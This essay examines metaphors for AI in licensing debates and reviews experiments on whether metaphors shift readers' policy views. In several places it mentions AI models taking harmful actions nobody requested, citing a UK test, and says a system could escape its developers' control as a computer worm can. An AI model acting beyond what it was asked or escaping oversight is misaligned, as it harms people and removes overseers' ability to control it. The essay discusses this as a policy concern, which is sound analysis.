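In a TED talk in April 2024, Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, proposed thinking of AI systems as "a new kind of digital species". He thought the usual word, "tools", no longer described what they can do. Quartz reported that he wanted the comparison to help people contain the technology and keep human agency at its centre. According to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Microsoft Executive Says AI Is a "New Kind of Digital Species"* (2024), he also told the audience not to take the comparison too literally, but predicted that people would come to see the systems as companions.

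Suleyman used the phrase again that October at the event recorded in Masters of Scale's *Is AI a new species?* His emphasis later changed, and in a 2025 essay, *We must build AI for people; not to be a person*, he warned against building systems that seem conscious.

The species comparison gives no clear answer on licences. Releasing a non-native animal into the wild should probably require permission, because an established population is hard to remove. The same reasoning applies to open models, since nobody can recall every copy. A companion, though, is something to welcome, and a person who takes the species idea seriously may ask what protection the systems deserve before asking who approved them. Suleyman's views fit both readings, since he aims for containment but also predicts companions.

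The species comparison reflects the fact that developers don't specify everything a trained model will do and have to study its behaviour to find out. It makes the unrequested actions in the UK test easier to understand than the electricity comparison does. Still, McKay, in *AI as a "New Digital Species"*, calls the image "likely premature", and Narayanan and Kapoor reject the picture of AI as a separate species that determines its own future.

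The species metaphor also draws attention away from the companies that build and own the systems, because a species has no manufacturer. AI companies choose the training data, decide when to release a model and collect the revenue, and Suleyman runs one of them. Brookings' complaint about the verb "decide" applies at least as strongly to a noun like "species".

The species analogy fails for licensing because a licence needs an applicant, and a species has none. A regulator can order a company to change its training, withdraw a product or pay for damage, so people have more choices than containing AI or learning to live with it. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, go further and argue that the law should cover large AI developers instead of particular models or uses, a proposal that would be hard to reach by thinking of AI as a species.

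### Using two comparisons in one paragraph

| Comparison | Licence before release? | Gets right | Hides | Breaking point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Too weak, or beside the point | One person can decide for millions | Mostly civilian uses | Anyone can copy an open model, but not enriched uranium |
| Nuclear power | Yes | A private company can endanger outsiders | Unforeseen uses | Examiners may not recognise a dangerous model in advance |
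| Electricity | No, regulate uses (or treat AI as a utility) | Uses vary widely | Misuse can be fast | Models can take steps that no user chose |
| New species | Unclear | Developers must discover how a model behaves | Companies' choices and profits | Regulators can give orders to a company, not to a species |

For an article about licensing, nuclear power is the most useful of these, and electricity makes a good partner for it because it brings in the ordinary uses that a reactor leaves out. The species comparison adds little to the plain statement that models sometimes do things nobody asked for. A writer who favours a narrow licence could put the case like this:

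> A company should need a licence before it releases its most capable AI models, as it would before starting up a nuclear reactor. Either could harm people far away who have no say in the decision. The comparison fails once a model's files are public, because nobody can recall them the way a regulator can close a reactor. Examiners must therefore finish testing a model before its release, and the country still needs defences against models already released. For most other purposes AI resembles electricity, in that hospitals and banks use it differently and their own regulators should set the rules. That comparison fails when a model takes harmful actions that no user requested. Rules for hospitals and banks cannot prevent this, so the examiners should test for it.

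## How far a metaphor changes readers' views

Maas cites the best-known test of whether a metaphor changes what people want from policy. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) asked 485 students to read a paragraph about rising crime in an invented city called Addison. Half read that crime was a "wild beast preying on" the city and "lurking in" every neighbourhood, and the rest read that it was a "virus infecting" the city and "plaguing" every neighbourhood. Both versions gave the same crime figures. The students then wrote what Addison should do.

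Seventy-four percent of those who read about a beast proposed enforcement, such as more police or harsher penalties, compared with 56% of those who read about a virus. The rest of the virus group wanted to look for root causes or improve things like schools and the economy. In a second experiment, conducted online, the two versions differed by a single word in the first sentence, and the gap was almost as large (71% to 54%). Hardly anyone noticed the influence. When asked which part of the paragraph had affected them most, most of the students chose the statistics and 3% chose the metaphor.

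The metaphor seems to work by shaping how people read what follows. When participants only gave a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading a paragraph without either metaphor, the word made no difference. In another version, people chose which of four issues to investigate. When the metaphor came in the first sentence, 40% of the beast group chose police or prisons, against 22% of the virus group, but it had no effect when it came in the last sentence. This suggests that writers should take most care over comparisons in their opening lines, although the evidence comes from two experiments with fewer than 200 people each.

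### A failed replication and a smaller effect

Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, pointed out that the original studies had no version without a metaphor, so it was unclear whether the beast, the virus or both had influenced readers. The paragraph in the one-word version also included phrases that could reinforce either metaphor, such as the city's weakened "defense systems". Steen and his colleagues added a version that called crime a "problem" and rewrote the paragraph without the supporting phrases.

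Four experiments, one in Dutch and three in English, tested whether calling crime a beast or a virus changed how people ranked five measures against it. They had 253, 259, 252 and 1,026 participants, and the metaphor made no difference in any of them. In the largest, on a scale from 0 (all reform) to 2 (all enforcement), the average was 1.05 for people who read "beast", 1.09 for "virus" and 1.10 for the plain word "problem". Two of the experiments also asked for people's preferences before they read the paragraph. In both, reading about crime increased support for enforcement, whichever word the paragraph used.

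Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, traced the disagreement to one of the five measures, which covered neighbourhood watch programmes and community outreach. In their earlier studies people had rated it slightly closer to enforcement than to reform, but by 2014 they rated it closer to reform. Thibodeau and Boroditsky reclassified it as reform and combined part of Steen's largest experiment with a new one of their own. With the new classification, 34.0% of people who read the beast metaphor preferred enforcement, compared with 29.6% of those who read the virus metaphor. Under the old classification, the virus readers had appeared more likely to prefer enforcement.

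A result that reverses when one item is reclassified isn't very secure. The other new experiment is better evidence because it left that item out and let readers choose only between police patrols and education reform. Patrols were the choice of 61.0% of those who read the beast metaphor and 53.4% of those who read the virus metaphor.

That difference is real, but less than half the size of the original one. In 2011, Thibodeau and Boroditsky wrote that a metaphor could produce a larger difference in opinion than party did. But in the two-option experiment, 70.7% of Republicans and 48.8% of Democrats chose patrols, a gap nearly three times as large as the one the metaphor produced.

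Steen and colleagues suggest that a metaphor may matter only when readers need it to understand the subject. Most people already have some idea of what crime is and what to do about it. If they are right, metaphors could influence readers more when the subject is less familiar, which is a reason to look at experiments on AI itself.

### Human-sounding words and warnings about AI

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, analysed responses from 815 people in the United States. Most read seven or eight pages of articles about either large language models or recommendation systems, which suggest things like films and products. Half of these article packets used anthropomorphic language. For example, the anthropomorphic version said that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other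 version referred to "the mechanisms behind them".

Before and after reading, people answered questions about who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans could lose control of it, whether it will replace workers, how well safety testing works, and whether AI is good for society. Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect. With both technologies combined, the Bayes factors favoured no effect on twelve of the thirteen outcomes and were inconclusive on the other, which was whether AI will match human teachers.

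When participants ranked how responsible the user, the developer and the AI system were, the wording made no clear difference. This counts against one of Brookings' worries, that words like "decide" lead readers to overlook the people behind a system. It doesn't weaken the case for plain verbs in statutes and contracts, where such verbs are useful because a court or a buyer can check them.

A separate group of 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards they had a more negative view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing, so a single reading session can change some opinions. Their views on losing control of AI did not clearly change, which is surprising given what they had read. The result on safety testing is less certain than the one on society, because the questions about testing differed before and after the reading and this text had no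 comparison group.

One of these articles warned that AI "may soon rival the immense power of nuclear weapons". The experiment can't show whether that comparison added anything to the arguments around it. Hou and colleagues conclude that the substance of a text may matter more than its style, but they allow that anthropomorphic wording could have small effects that build up over years of reading. Their experiment tested scattered words and phrases, and an article organised around one comparison might have a stronger effect.

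Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, found that Americans who read a text framing AI as "social progress" supported AI more than those who read one framing it as "Pandora's box". Pictures of virtual assistants, personal robots or menacing film AIs had no effect by themselves, but they changed the texts' effect. The two texts differ in message as well as metaphor, since one presents AI as a benefit and the other warns about it. To test the metaphor alone, an experimenter would have to keep the warning and replace Pandora's box with another metaphor for the same danger.

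### "Echo" and "amplification"

The largest set of tests comes from the FrameWorks Institute, a US non-profit that advises advocacy groups on how to present social issues. *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) recommends two metaphors for explaining bias, saying that AI "echoes" and "amplifies" the biases in its training data. The evidence includes three survey waves of 7,867 US adults in total. Participants read one of 32 short messages, or nothing, then said how far they agreed with various statements.

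| Message | Statement | Change in agreement, compared with people who read nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Echo | Biased generative AI causes harm | +1.75% (not statistically significant) |
| Echo, plus a passage on power | Biased generative AI causes harm | +6.50% (significant) |
| Amplification | AI is unbiased | −3.99% (significant) |
| Amplification | Biased AI causes harm | +3.57% (marginal) |

These changes are small, and the metaphors may not have caused them. The echo message also told people that AI finds patterns in data, that it isn't conscious, that humans are involved throughout, and that society is biased. Any of that could have changed their answers, because the control group read none of it. The version that worked best added a political claim, that "the powerful have lots of control and the rest of us have very little".

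The third wave of surveys allowed a better test, because its echo and amplification messages were nearly identical apart from the metaphor, much like the beast and virus paragraphs. But in its published results, FrameWorks Institute compares each message only with the group that read nothing. It also publishes figures for only the few messages and outcomes that support its recommendations. With so many tests, some would probably look successful by chance.

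The surveys ran between July 2022 and March 2023, according to the methods supplement. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so many participants would have had little or no experience of chatbots. People who use one every day might react differently to being told that AI is a process for finding patterns.

### When a frame that tests well hides the problem

FrameWorks chose its frames to serve goals it had already set, including support for regulation and for using AI in the public interest. Policy writers all do something similar. In a review of the psychology of framing, Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) treat framing as a natural and unavoidable part of communication. They also ask whether framing threatens people's autonomy or whether people are responding rationally to different wording. The answer probably depends on what a frame leaves out.

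FrameWorks recommends defining AI as a computer process for "identifying patterns in large amounts of data" and adding that AI isn't aware or conscious as humans are. In focus groups and interviews, people who had said that AI might one day "take over" seemed reassured when they heard this. FrameWorks regards that as progress, because the conversation could then turn to bias and to the people who control AI.

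Calling AI a process for finding patterns in data works well in an article about predictive policing, because it directs readers to the data, where the problem starts. Police have historically patrolled some Black neighbourhoods more heavily and made more arrests there, so a system trained on arrest records sends still more police to the same places.

Describing AI as pattern-finding works badly in an article about whether AI companies should need a licence. The relevant feature there is that some models take harmful actions nobody requested, and a reader who thinks of AI as pattern-finding would have little reason to expect this. It is also a mistake to be reassured by AI's lack of consciousness, because a system can escape its developers' control without being conscious, as a computer worm can. There may be other good reasons to think AI will stay under control.

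The FrameWorks Institute admits that the definition "does not capture every technical nuance". It says the definition gives ordinary readers a starting point, to which experts can add complexity later, and that the aim was to discuss AI's effects on society, not to write a technical primer. This is a fair defence of a simple definition in a leaflet about bias.

The argument that complexity can come later is less convincing when applied to readers' fears of losing control of AI, because FrameWorks presents the drop in those fears as a benefit of the definition. The report calls them "unrealized dystopian concerns", and FrameWorks Institute's August 2026 toolkit describes the idea of AI as an autonomous force threatening humanity as an unproductive storyline. Readers who no longer have these fears may never ask for a more complex explanation.

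The surveys could not have detected this, because they partly measured agreement with FrameWorks. For example, they counted the belief that AI can develop consciousness as a misconception, although this is disputed. A message can therefore test well by moving people towards one side of an argument.

FrameWorks looks for side effects that would weaken its own case. It warns that saying AI isn't conscious could make it seem objective and error-free, and that the word "echo" could lead people to blame individual programmers for bias. A writer can also ask whether people on the other side, such as those who worry about losing control of AI, would accept the definition as fair.

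### Legislators, and the metaphors people already have

Most of these experiments used students or online survey panels rather than lawmakers. Schiff and Schiff, who direct an AI governance lab at Purdue University, tested messages on state legislators. In late 2021 they worked with a non-partisan think tank to email all roughly 7,300 state legislators in the United States, inviting them to a webinar on AI. Some emails told a story, such as the growing competition between the US and China or the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Others offered expert information, and a control version only introduced the think tank.

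The stories increased engagement by 30% over the control email, about as much as the expert information did. Emails about ethics and social effects did as well as emails about the economy and geopolitics, regardless of the legislator's party. Legislators in states that had not yet passed laws on AI were more likely to respond.

This is only indirect evidence about how comparisons influence readers. The experiment tested stories, and a true story about one man's arrest doesn't compare AI to anything. Engagement meant clicking a link, or registering for or attending the webinar, and a legislator could do any of these without changing their mind about a bill. The result does suggest that a writer can get a legislator's attention with a concrete case instead of a comparison, and a case has the advantage of being about AI itself.

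Readers also have their own comparisons. For *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked Americans between May 2023 and August 2024 for the best metaphor for how AI works, and collected 11,790 usable answers. They sorted most of these into 20 groups. The largest were tool and brain, at about 10% each, and search engine, at 9%. Over the period, people became more likely to describe AI as a teacher, a friend or an assistant, and less likely to call it a computer.

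Nuclear weapons and electricity are not among the 20 groups, and the group closest to a new species is "lifeform", at 2%. This may be partly because the question was about how AI works rather than how to govern it. Still, the result suggests that when a writer compares AI to a reactor, many readers have to set aside a picture of it as a calculator or a helpful assistant.

People who described AI as a god or a brain tended to trust it more and be more willing to use it, while those who called it a thief tended to trust it less. These are correlations, and the distrust may come before the metaphor. For example, an illustrator who believes that AI companies took their work may call AI a thief because they already distrust it. The metaphors, the attitudes that Cheng and colleagues inferred from them, and people's age, gender, race and use of AI tools together explained about a fifth of the variation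 in trust.

### Whether two comparisons work better than one

A metaphor may influence people without their noticing, and seeing a second one might help them recognise its effect. *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2013) offers some support for this. In one experiment, people saw the beast and virus metaphors side by side and were asked whether they seemed to favour different policies. They could tell that the virus suggested reform and the beast enforcement. In the other experiments, where people saw only one metaphor, they rarely named it as an influence.

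So readers can work out what a comparison implies when they are shown a second one and asked. This doesn't show that they would do so unprompted, or that their own opinions would improve. The beast and the virus are also competing metaphors, whereas the licensing paragraph at the end of the previous section uses nuclear power and electricity for different purposes and explains where each comparison fails.

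A thesis by Obozintsev is closer to AI policy. In an experiment with university students, an article that contained both the "social progress" and the "Pandora's box" frames produced stronger positive emotions about AI but had no other discernible effect on their views. This result may help someone who wants readers to feel better about AI, but it is weak evidence on whether two comparisons help readers understand it. As in Bingaman's study, the two frames also carry different messages.

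None of these AI experiments gave readers two comparisons for the same policy question and then tested their understanding. A direct test could give one group the licensing paragraph as it stands, another a version with only the nuclear comparison, and a third the same facts in plain words. All three groups would then say whether they supported a licence and what it could not prevent. If the group that read both comparisons understood these limits better, two comparisons would be worth the extra space, even if support for the licence was the same in every group.
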